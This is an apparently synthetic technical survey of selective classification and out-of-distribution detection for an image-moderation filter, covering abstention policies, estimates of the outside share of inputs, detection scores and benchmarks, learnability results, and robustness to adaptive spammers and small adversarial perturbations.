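When d is below 0.92, the filter abstains on some pictures of both kinds, and each unit increase in d reduces the loss from abstentions by 0.1 while adding only 0.02 to the loss from errors. Above 0.92, the filter already answers every common picture, so each further unit reduces the loss from abstentions by only 0.001. The best d is therefore 0.92. At that value, the filter answers 0.92 × 0.01/0.089, or about 10%, of the rare pictures, and its worst-case loss is 0.008 from abstentions plus 0.018 from errors.

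| Policy | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0.100 |
| Always predict | 0.098 |
| Predict on common pictures, abstain on rare ones | 0.0273 |
| Taylor's policy | 0.0264 |

The figure for always predicting assumes that the filter gets every rare picture wrong. This is possible because the bound allows an average error of 2% under P, and rare pictures make up only 1% of ordinary uploads.

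These worst cases depend on e(x) being the same for every sender. A spammer can break that assumption by choosing the pictures within a broad kind that the filter misclassifies. If the filter misclassifies every outside picture of either kind and 2% of ordinary ones, Taylor's policy loses 0.054, about twice its supposed worst case. The kinds have to be narrow enough that a spammer can't choose within them, but p and q are harder to know for narrower kinds.

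### Many inputs

A filter handles a long series of uploads, and its prediction may change from one to the next. Let α(x) be the expected number of times that x appears among n test inputs. If costs add up, the policy affects the total expected loss only through the expected number of times it uses the classifier on each x. The order of the inputs and the history so far make no difference, so one fixed policy is as good as any other:

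π(x) = min(1, d·p(x)/α(x)).

The best d minimises c·Σ max(0, α(x) − d·p(x)) + d·b. When every upload has the same predicted density q, α(x) = n·q(x), and the policy is the same as before.

When the predictions differ from one upload to the next, choosing a rule for the whole series can guarantee a smaller loss than choosing one for each upload separately. Suppose ten pictures are equally common in training and each will arrive exactly once, in an order known in advance. The next picture has p = 0.1 and q = 1, so its error could be as high as 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. That is twice the loss of 0.1 from abstaining, so a filter with a separately chosen rule for each upload refers all ten pictures to the moderator and loses 1 in total. But the error can't be 0.2 on all ten, since the average is at most 0.02. A filter with a rule chosen for the whole series answers every time and loses at most 0.2 in total.

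Taylor pointed out two ways to use more information. First, a developer may have measured the classifier's error on several distributions, while the derivation uses only one. If the classifier's average error is also at most b₂ under a second density p₂, the condition on each input loosens to q(x)π(x) ≤ d·p(x) + d₂·p₂(x), and the limit on error losses becomes d·b + d₂·b₂. Second, if the system predicts that it will receive a kind of input that its training data barely cover, it could send some examples to a person to label in advance.

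### Answering unfamiliar inputs at random

Taylor was uneasy that the policy sometimes uses the classifier on every input with p(x) > 0, however unfamiliar. She thought this suggested a flaw in the approach, even if adversarial assumptions justify it.

Choosing at random hedges against not knowing whether the filter's error on rare pictures is above or below the abstention cost. In the example, answering 10% of them improves the worst case by only 0.0009. Random choice is also a poor policy if the designer has good reason to expect spam. If a spammer uploads ten thousand copies of a rare picture that always fools the filter, the policy publishes about 1,030 of them and the total loss is about 1,930, compared with 1,000 if all are referred.

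This objection now looks minor. Kalai and Kanade also found that random abstention reduces the loss only slightly, and their guarantees hold for selectors that don't randomize.

### When the prediction is wrong

An inaccurate q is a more serious problem. Suppose the filter uses q = 1% as the share of uploads from outside when the true share is 10%. It then answers 55% of rare pictures instead of 10%, and its worst-case loss is 0.062 rather than the 0.021 it calculates.

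More generally, if the true density of an input is never more than k times the predicted density, the loss from wrong answers is at most k·d·b. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Taylor, discusses a similar "grain of truth" assumption about labels. The system's prior may be wrong, but it must give every possible labelling at least 1/k of the probability the true prior gives it. Taylor reported encouraging early results for some settings, including online supervised learning, but had not finished the work.

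Taylor also suggested using many predictors, only one of which needs to be accurate. The condition on each input must then hold for every predictor, so the policy compares p(x) with the highest density that any of them gives to x. This leads to more abstention, because a single predictor that gives x too high a density can stop the classifier from answering.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) applies the same kind of caution to an agent that acts in an environment. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over a set of models of that environment, and it may defer to a mentor. Given an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to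 zero. However, the agent is idealised, and the result does not give a practical way to compute its choices.

Other researchers removed the need for a prediction. Goldwasser and colleagues used a batch of unlabelled test inputs instead, and Kalai and Kanade showed that this loses almost nothing compared with knowing P and Q. *Ambiguity Detection* proposes a penalty on the share of all possible inputs that a classifier labels as anything other than "unknown", so that its labels extend only slightly beyond the training data. This method needs no prediction either, but the essay has no experiments and, according to the essay, nobody could sample the space of images densely enough to measure that share directly.

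### Timestamps and other telltale features

If each input includes its time of arrival, every test input has a later time than any training input. Then p(x) is zero for every test input, and Taylor's policy always abstains.

Deleting the timestamp solves this case, but many features together can have the same effect. Suppose a picture has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of training pictures and 60% of test pictures. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1 for a single feature and about 0.7 for all 100 together. If the features are unrelated to the filter's errors, the extra abstentions have no benefit.

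Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. They need *overlap*, meaning that people with any given set of characteristics could be in either group. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that a strict version of overlap limits how far the groups' characteristics can differ on average, and that this limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. Researchers often record more about each person to make the comparison fairer, but doing so makes overlap less plausible.

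Taylor thought some further constraint on the classifier might solve the timestamp problem but did not work one out. The simplest constraint is to assume that e(x) doesn't depend on the time. The designer can then leave the time out of p and q, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. But the designer has to know which features are irrelevant, and time is sometimes relevant, as it was for the lung-scan classifier that had never seen a case of COVID.

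The main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues is less easily misled, because it rejects an input only when classifiers that fit the training labels disagree about it. If no classifier in the family uses the timestamp, a new date causes no disagreement. Their second algorithm does not use the labels and rejects any input it can identify as almost certainly test data, and they warn that it may reject inputs unnecessarily. Even the main algorithm can be misled if the family includes a rule such as "explicit if uploaded after today", which fits every training label, so it solves the timestamp problem only for restricted families of classifiers.

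### Costs that don't add up

Taylor's bounds assume that the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. Her counterexample is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade looks harmless, because a random trader would have made it half the time. But some sequences of a million trades could encode a dangerous program, and a rule that evaluates each trade separately and adds up the results would miss this.

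Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiplied payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff of each decision is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner never observes these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

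Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a family that is learnable in the ordinary sense. It also requires *local generalization*, meaning the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Under these conditions, the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of inputs on which it asks for help falls to zero. This only partly answers Taylor's objection. In the trading example, whether the next trade is safe depends on what is already in the file, so two moments with similar share prices may require opposite advice. Local generalization could hold only if the input also described the file.

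### Decisions that change later inputs

Taylor's derivation also assumes that the classifier's answers don't affect the test inputs. This assumption fails for spammers who adapt to the filter and for the disguised tanks that Taylor and colleagues described.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each action affects the next state, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. However, the number of states must be finite, and the unknown losses still add up over time.

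In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can face infinitely many states and take irreversible actions. They compare its reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state, with each facing the consequences of its own actions. At each step a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it only if the mentor has already recommended that action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks for help. A filter built this way would publish a picture only if a moderator had already approved a close match. They proved that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time. They know of two earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and by Kosoy (2019). Both assume a finite number of states, and their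 bounds grow in proportion to that number, which is about 10³⁰ even if the states are just black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels.

The newer guarantee takes many steps to become useful. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on requests for help over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With n = 10 and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 requests, ignoring constant factors, and a photograph needs far more than ten numbers. The result also requires either that the adversary not concentrate the inputs too heavily on a few possibilities, or that the mentor's policy come from a family with finite *Littlestone dimension*. A spammer who uploads one picture ten thousand times violates the first condition. The second is stricter than requiring finite VC dimension, and even simple thresholds on a line fail it.

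## Estimating the probability that an input is out of distribution

The mixture rule and Taylor's policy both depend on how common an input is in the test stream compared with the training data, which a real filter has to estimate. The OOD probability

r(x) = 1 − (1 − ε)p(x)/q(x)

has two unknowns: the density ratio p(x)/q(x) and the outside share ε. With enough training and test inputs, a developer can estimate the ratio. The outside share is harder, and sometimes even unlimited data would not settle it.

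### What an alarm means

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of outside inputs and 5% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged picture came from outside is

0.9ε / [0.9ε + 0.05(1 − ε)],

which depends heavily on ε. The filter should abstain when the probability exceeds r* = 0.082.

| Outside share | r after an alarm | r without an alarm | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|---|
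| 0.4% | 0.067 | 0.0004 | Predict, even after an alarm |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.001 | Abstain only after an alarm |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.095 | Abstain, even without an alarm |

When ε is 0.4%, false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 14 to one, so acting on the alarms gives a slightly higher expected loss than ignoring them. Solving for ε shows that the alarm affects the decision only when ε is between about 0.5% and 46%. A rough estimate of ε is therefore enough for this filter unless the true value is near either limit.

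A numerical score works in the same way, with 0.9 replaced by the rate at which outside inputs receive that score and 0.05 by the rate for ordinary inputs. Developers can measure the rate for ordinary inputs on training data they have set aside. The rate for outside inputs depends on A, and developers usually have no sample of A.

### What data reveal about the outside share

Suppose the owner has so many ordinary pictures and uploads that P and Q are known exactly. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that ε can still take many values. Starting from the true mixture, count a further share γ of the ordinary inputs as outside ones:

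Q = (1 − ε − γ)P + (ε + γ)A′, where A′ = (εA + γP)/(ε + γ).

The test stream is identical under both descriptions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. In the extreme case, ε is 1 and A is Q, meaning that every upload comes from outside and most outsiders behave like ordinary users.

The data do determine the smallest possible share. Since q(x) is at least (1 − ε)p(x) for every input, 1 − ε cannot exceed the lowest value of q(x)/p(x), and therefore

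ε ≥ 1 − min q(x)/p(x).

This minimum share equals the true share only if A contains no part of P, meaning that a(x)/p(x) is zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, for some ordinary inputs. Statisticians call this condition *irreducibility*. It holds, for example, if ordinary users send some kind of picture that spammers never send.

P and A can overlap completely and still meet the condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the ordinary curve is at least as wide as the outside one. The ratio a(x)/p(x) then approaches 0 far out on the ordinary side. The condition fails if the outside curve is wider. For example, if the outside curve has the same mean as the ordinary one and twice the standard deviation, a(x)/p(x) never falls below 0.5, and the minimum share is half the true share.

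In the earlier example of common and rare pictures, the ratio q/p was lowest for common pictures, at 0.92, so the outside share is at least 8%. The true share was 10%, but the same uploads could also come from a spammer who sends 8% of them, all rare, or from one who sends 30%, mostly common. If the share is above about 15.5%, r exceeds 0.082 even for common pictures, and the filter should refer everything.

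Using the minimum share does little harm if the extra "outside" pictures are like ordinary ones, because the filter gets only 2% of those wrong. But a spammer could copy the ordinary mix of common and rare pictures while choosing, within each kind, the ones the filter misclassifies, and the minimum share would not count these.

With limited data, a detector gives a simple lower bound on the outside share ε. If it flags a fraction u of test inputs and v of ordinary ones, then ε is at least (u − v)/(1 − v). At an outside share of 10%, the detector described above flags 13.5% of uploads, so the bound is 8.9%. Blanchard and colleagues search a family of detectors for the best such bound and subtract an allowance for sampling error. The result converges to the minimum share as samples grow, given suitable families.

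They also prove that no comparable upper bound exists. Unless the set of possible inputs is finite, any upper confidence bound that is valid for every P and A is trivial, because outside inputs can be arbitrarily hard to tell from ordinary ones. An owner can therefore establish that a stream contains spam, but can't rule spam out. For any sample size and any estimation method, some P and A make the average error at least a fixed constant, so no speed of convergence can be guaranteed.

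Irreducibility fails in some practical problems. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes a physicist who knows the energies of gamma rays from caesium-137 and wants to know what fraction of a detector's readings come from it. Background radiation covers all of these energies and more, so standard methods attribute some of the background to the caesium. In the image filter, the same mistake would overstate the ordinary share and understate ε.

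Their solution is to use extra knowledge about some of the inputs. Rearranging the definition of r(x) gives

1 − ε = (1 − r(x)) · q(x)/p(x),

so knowing r for one kind of input is enough to find ε. If moderators trace the senders of a sample of common pictures and find that 2.2% came from outside, then 1 − ε is 0.978 × 0.92, or 0.90. Even a rough upper limit on the chance that such pictures are ordinary can reduce the bias, and it never increases it. Moderators could also trace a random sample of all uploads and measure ε directly. This works poorly when outside inputs are rare, since 500 uploads would contain only about five at a share of 1%.

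### Estimating the density ratio from test inputs

A developer who has unlabelled test inputs can train a second classifier to tell them from training inputs. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of each and learns the correct probability s(x) that x is a test input. Then s(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and the density ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

If s(x) is 0.6, the input is 1.5 times as common in the test stream as in training. If 10% of test inputs are out of distribution, the probability that this input is one of them is r(x) = 1 − 0.9/1.5 = 0.4.

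This method ranks inputs correctly even when ε is unknown. Dividing the mixture by p(x) gives q(x)/p(x) = (1 − ε) + ε·a(x)/p(x), so an input with a higher q/p also has a higher a/p. Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove that the best detector for telling P from Q, at any given false-alarm rate, is also the best for telling P from A. The developer needs ε only to set the threshold.

The method can also find out-of-distribution inputs in regions where ordinary ones are common. It would miss a single explicit picture that resembles a holiday snapshot, but ten thousand copies would make such pictures noticeably more common than in the training data.

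Rare outside inputs are much harder to find. Blanchard and colleagues bound how many more outside inputs the learned detector misses than the best detector in the family. This bound is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the outside share, and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample sizes. If the outside share falls from 10% to 1%, the same guarantee therefore requires about a hundred times as much data. If ε is zero, the two samples come from the same distribution and the second classifier can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small number of artificial, evenly spread inputs to the test sample, so that the classifier learns to reject inputs that are rare under P when there are no real outside inputs. Any real outside inputs outweigh the artificial ones.

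Deciding whether to abstain also requires more precise estimates than ranking inputs does. At an outside share of 1%, the filter's limit of 1.08 on q/p corresponds to s(x) = 0.519, while an input equally common in both samples has s(x) = 0.5. To distinguish an 8% increase in one kind of picture from chance at two standard errors, the developer would need about 1,250 pictures of that kind in each sample.

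### Scores that need only the trained classifier

Most research on OOD detection has assumed that developers have no test inputs in advance, and has looked for a score they can compute from a trained classifier. *SABRE* (2026) traces this work to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who in 2017 treated a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of novelty. Softmax converts a network's raw class scores, called *logits*, into probabilities that sum to 1.

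Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the more likely class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. The *energy score*, introduced in 2020, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It is 2.1 in the first case and 12.1 in the second, so it can distinguish an input that barely activates any class from one that strongly activates two.

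Other scores measure distance using a picture's *features*, the list of numbers that the last layers of a network compute for it. The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to nearby training examples.

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, note that choosing the best threshold requires knowing the test distribution. They set theirs so that 95% of training inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but leaves unknown the share of out-of-distribution inputs that will be rejected. They tried nine scores with nine classifiers on 32 tasks in which the test images came from a new setting, such as cartoons when the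 classifier had been trained on photographs, art and sketches. Accuracy generally fell as the score rose, so the scores were informative. But in some settings the classifier had to reject too many images for the accuracy it gained.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network. All the versions were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but with different training methods. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons in which each score ranked an image from the first group above one from the second, where chance is 50%. The GRAM score uses statistics of the features in many layers of the network.

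| Score | Correctly labelled vs mislabelled ordinary images | Correctly labelled ordinary vs outside images | Mislabelled ordinary vs outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

All three are about equally good at separating outside images from ordinary ones that the network labels correctly. They differ on ordinary images that the network mislabels. Softmax confidence often fails to distinguish these from outside images, while GRAM contains no information about whether a label is right.

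Krumpl and colleagues found no detector that was best for every network. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in results, more than either did alone. Detection tended to improve as a network's accuracy rose to that of the standard version, but became slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard version, probably because their designers had developed them on it.

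### Why density models can rate outside inputs as likely

A developer might instead model p(x) and reject inputs with low density. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if a(x) is the same wherever ordinary inputs occur. A spammer who concentrates on common kinds of pictures violates this assumption.

Out-of-distribution inputs can have a higher density than ordinary ones. Suppose a picture has 1,000 independent pixels, each white with probability 0.6. The most probable single picture is all white. But ordinary pictures have about 600 white pixels, and there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. The all-white picture almost never occurs, yet a density threshold would always accept it. Müller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models gave high likelihoods to inputs from a changed distribution even when the models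 were plainly wrong about those inputs.

Density also depends on how the developer encodes a picture. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which pictures have the highest density, but it does not change the ratio p(x)/q(x), because both densities change by the same factor.

### Combining two scores

The filter should refer both ambiguous and outside images, so a score that confuses the two may do little harm. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) shows that a better OOD detector can therefore make a worse selector. In one of its tests, the ordinary images came from 200 ImageNet classes and the outside ones from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The energy score separated ordinary from outside images better than softmax confidence did, but only because it gave higher scores to ordinary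 images that the network had mislabelled. It was no better at separating outside images from correctly labelled ones, and worse at finding mistakes.

Their own method, called SIRC, combines a confidence score S₁ with a second score S₂ that tends to be lower for outside inputs:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a])).

Here S₁max is the highest possible confidence. S₂ is computed from the features alone, for example from their overall size. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of ordinary inputs, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. The selector abstains when C is low.

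If the network's confidence is 0.95, its doubt is 0.05. For a picture with an average S₂, the formula multiplies this doubt by only 1.05, so for ordinary pictures the selector behaves almost as if it used confidence alone. The formula doubles the doubt when S₂ is three standard deviations below average, and multiplies it by 21 when S₂ is six below.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on several networks with nine kinds of out-of-distribution data, including textures, medical images and random noise. It consistently matched or beat softmax confidence alone, while existing OOD detectors did not. But SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt by a factor based on the image's features, so it accepts any image classified with complete confidence, however unusual those features are. The optimal rule avoids this weakness by adding the density ratio to the expected error.

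The *plug-in estimators* of Narasimhan and colleagues, which replace each unknown quantity in an optimal rule with an estimate, keep that sum. Their first version needs only ordinary training data. It uses softmax confidence to estimate the true probability of the best label, and any existing OOD score to estimate the density ratio. But a score that ranks inputs well may still be a poor estimate of the density ratio, since doubling the score need not mean that the input is twice as typical of A. Such an error of scale changes how much weight the sum gives to each term.

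Their second version also uses a "wild" sample that mixes ordinary and outside inputs, such as a month's unlabelled uploads. It trains the classifier and an OOD score together. As the amount of data grows, the solutions to its loss functions approach the quantities in the optimal rule. On standard image benchmarks, both versions were competitive with existing methods for rejecting ambiguous and outside images at different abstention rates.

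Some developers instead train the detector on a collection of sample outliers. It learns to recognise those samples, but real outliers may differ from them. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the collected outliers but only 30% of real spam, and falsely flags 5% of ordinary pictures. If 1% of pictures are spam, the owner would calculate from the 99% figure that a flagged picture has a 17% chance of being spam, and would refer it to the moderator. The true chance is under 6%, so the filter should predict rather than abstain.

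The choice of benchmark measure can also mislead. In the synthetic-data test described earlier, Franc and colleagues found that two common measures ranked three selectors in opposite orders. One measure is based only on how well a score separates ordinary from outside inputs. It ranked the selector based on the density ratio first and the one based on expected error last. The order was reversed under the other measure, which also takes into account whether accepted inputs receive the right label. The selector that both measures ranked second did best under the limits on acceptance.

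### Where detection stands

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, then report the percentage of out-of-distribution images it also accepts. This figure has fallen substantially on familiar test sets. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average of 20.0% over four sets of out-of-distribution images, compared with 56.6% for the energy score. However, the new method's classifier was less accurate on ordinary images, at 69% compared with 79%.

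Harder images give a very different result. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 images used to test ImageNet classifiers and left 2,597 of them without any of the 1,000 class labels. Annotators examined each of these using reverse image search and AI-generated descriptions. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled an electric ray.

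Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on one of the strongest classifiers, and the table gives the best result for each test set. The last column gives the outside shares at which an alarm would affect the filter's decision, using the costs and error rates of the running example.

| Outside images | Accepted by the best detector | Outside shares at which an alarm matters |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.4% to 88% |
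| NINCO, a set checked for ImageNet classes | 16.9% | 0.5% to 33% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% | 0.9% to 15% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 1.3% to 11.5% |

For the plants, a rough guess at the share of outside images would almost always be good enough. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the detector is useful only within a fairly narrow range. These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, which a site owner cannot do. But Fi-ImageNet-1k is also unusually difficult, because its images had already fooled the people who assembled ImageNet, and over half show a close relative of the originally labeled class. Outside uploads to a typical website would probably be easier to detect on average, though a spammer has good reason to look for difficult ones.

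The best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k came from a model that compares images with written names. It measures how similar a picture is to the names of the 1,000 known classes and to a list of names outside them, and it accepts the picture if the known classes account for enough of the total similarity. With a list of about 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, written by a language model, it accepted 51.3% of the outside images. With the correct names of the outside objects, it accepted 6.0%. The model therefore represented the pictures well enough, but it lacked the right names for the objects in A.

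*SABRE* criticises the common assumption that a detector will perform as well in real use as it does on a benchmark. The table supports this, since the same classifier's best catch rate ranges from 35% to 99%. A developer who uses a benchmark's catch rate in Bayes' rule assumes that the out-of-distribution inputs in real use will resemble the benchmark's.

### When detection is learnable at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a learner that sees only labelled examples from P. It must put ordinary inputs in the right classes and outside inputs in an extra class, without knowing ε. They call detection *learnable* if, as the training set grows, the learner's expected loss approaches the lowest loss achievable within its family of classifiers, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of P and A.

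If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose ordinary users and spammers both send a certain kind of picture. The best classifier accepts it when ε is small and rejects it when ε is large, as in the detector example. A learner trained only on data from P gets the same data in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

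Detection can be impossible even when ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classifier families of finite VC dimension in which, for every input, some classifier rejects it, and some classifiers accept infinitely many inputs. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a learner cannot tell from the data whether inputs in a gap are ordinary or out of distribution. For standard fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite.

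Stronger assumptions make detection possible. For example, if P is one of a finite number of known possibilities, detection is learnable exactly when, for each possible P, a single classifier is nearly the best in the family both on ordinary inputs and on every outside distribution that could accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detection algorithm will work everywhere and that different situations need different algorithms.

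Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on P and A. They show that detection can still be unlearnable when P and A do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every outside input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner accepts an input only if no permitted outside distribution could have produced it, which in this case means accepting any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outside input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training examples cover more of the space.

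This result gives some support to distance scores, but it can require a very large number of examples. If ordinary inputs spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result that doesn't require a gap when either the ordinary or the outside density is smooth enough. They also note that knowing ε can make detection learnable even when P and A overlap.

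For the image filter, these theorems rule out a detector that learns only from ordinary pictures and works against every possible spammer. A spammer who can upload anything can send pictures as close to ordinary ones as he likes, so the filter cannot rely on a gap between the two. The theorems do not apply to a learner that also sees unlabelled test inputs, like the one Blanchard and colleagues studied. They also concern recognising out-of-distribution inputs, and the filter does not have to recognise all of these, because it can safely publish a harmless picture from an unfamiliar source.

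## Allowing for attackers who adapt to the rule

A detector's catch rate applies to the outside inputs on which its developer measured it. A spammer who knows which pictures the filter refers to a moderator, or learns this by uploading some and seeing which appear, will send different ones. The outside distribution A then shifts towards inputs that the filter accepts and mislabels. The OOD probability r(x) = εa(x)/q(x) changes too, even if ordinary users behave as before. A kind of picture that was almost certainly harmless last month may be a likely attack this month, because spammers have learned that the filter accepts it.

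### What adaptation costs

Take the detector that flags 90% of outside inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, with an outside share of 10%. A flagged picture has an r of 0.67 and an unflagged one has 0.012. The threshold r* is 0.082, so the filter abstains on flagged pictures and answers the rest. Its expected loss per upload is

0.9 × (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.02) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.041.

If the spammer alters his pictures until the detector catches only 10% of them, the outside part rises from 0.019 to 0.091, while ordinary uploads still contribute 0.022. The total is then 0.113, worse than the 0.1 of a filter that refers everything.

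If the detector catches a share t of the attacks, the loss is 0.1216 − 0.09t. The detector beats referring everything only if it catches more than 24% of attacks. If it catches less than 4%, it is worse than no detector, because the false alarms add more loss than the catches remove.

An owner who knew the catch rate had fallen to 10% would correctly refer every picture under the mixture rule, because even an unflagged picture would have an r of 0.095. But then no spam would get through, the spammer might give up, and the filter would be left referring harmless pictures. The rule is right for any fixed A, but here A depends on the rule. The owner should compare rules by the loss each would have after the attacker has responded to it. For a detector, that means using the lowest catch rate an attacker can bring about, which may be far below the rate on past attacks.

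*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player announces a rule and the other then responds. In its main example, applicants have true scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 deserve a positive label. Every applicant wants a positive label and can misreport his score, but he loses more by telling a larger lie. Suppose a lie of more than 1 is never worthwhile.

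If the classifier accepts every reported score of 0 or more, all the applicants with true scores between −1 and 0 misreport their scores and are wrongly accepted. They make up a quarter of the total, so the loss is 0.25. If the classifier instead abstains on reported scores between −1 and 1, an undeserving applicant would have to lie by more than 1 to be accepted, and none does. Deserving applicants with true scores between 0 and 1 report a score of 1, and the classifier rightly accepts them. It abstains only on the quarter with true scores between −1 and 0, so with c = 0.1 the loss is 0.025.

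Abstaining therefore deters manipulation as well as avoiding mistakes. But in this example, moving the cut-off for acceptance from 0 to 1 would deter it equally well without any drawback. Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed, which rules this out. The owner must also know how much manipulation is worthwhile for an attacker. For the image filter, this is how far a spammer can distort an explicit picture before it is useless to him.

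### Small changes to ordinary pictures

In much of the research on adversarial inputs, the attacker can make only a small change to an ordinary input. For example, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. A well-chosen change of this size can make a network predict the wrong label with high confidence.

The true r(x) may be close to 1 for such a picture, because ordinary users would almost never produce that exact pattern of pixels. An estimate of r(x) may not show this, because a density model fitted to a finite sample tends to give almost the same density to two pictures that differ so little. If the attacker starts from an ordinary mix of pictures, no recognisable kind of picture becomes more common in the test stream either.

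Small changes can also make an ordinary input look like an outside one. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on both ordinary and outside inputs greatly reduced detection accuracy.

A classifier can also abstain when an input is close to the *decision boundary*, where the predicted label changes. An attacker who can make only small changes to an input will often move it just across the boundary. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) starts with *adversarial training*, which trains a classifier on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Its simpler method then abstains on every input within a distance m of the boundary.

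The signed margin of an ordinary image is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier mislabels the image. F(z) is the share of ordinary images with a signed margin below z, and ρ is the largest change the attacker can make.

- The classifier mislabels or abstains on a share F(m) of unaltered images.
- An attack succeeds only if the altered image has a signed margin below −m. The change moves the margin by at most ρ, so the original margin must have been below ρ − m. The attacker can therefore succeed on at most a share F(ρ − m) of images.

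A larger m protects more images from attack but leaves more ordinary images unanswered. When m equals ρ, the attacker can succeed only on images that the classifier already gets wrong.

Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary exactly for a large network. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack each incoming image and abstain if they can change its label within distance m. This is slow, and it works only as well as their attack does.

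Their second method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), jointly trains the classifier and the region where it abstains. The network has an extra output for "abstain". Training rewards only the right label on an ordinary image, but either the right label or abstention on an attacked one. The attacks used in training must therefore search for images that the network mislabels without abstaining.

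The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 levels. "Attackable" is the share of images that an attack turned into accepted mistakes. The last column gives an upper limit on the loss when c = 0.1 and attackers alter a random 10% of the images, causing an abstention wherever they cannot cause a mistake.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Attackable | Loss |
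|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% | 0.257 |
| Margin of 4 levels | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 0.126 |
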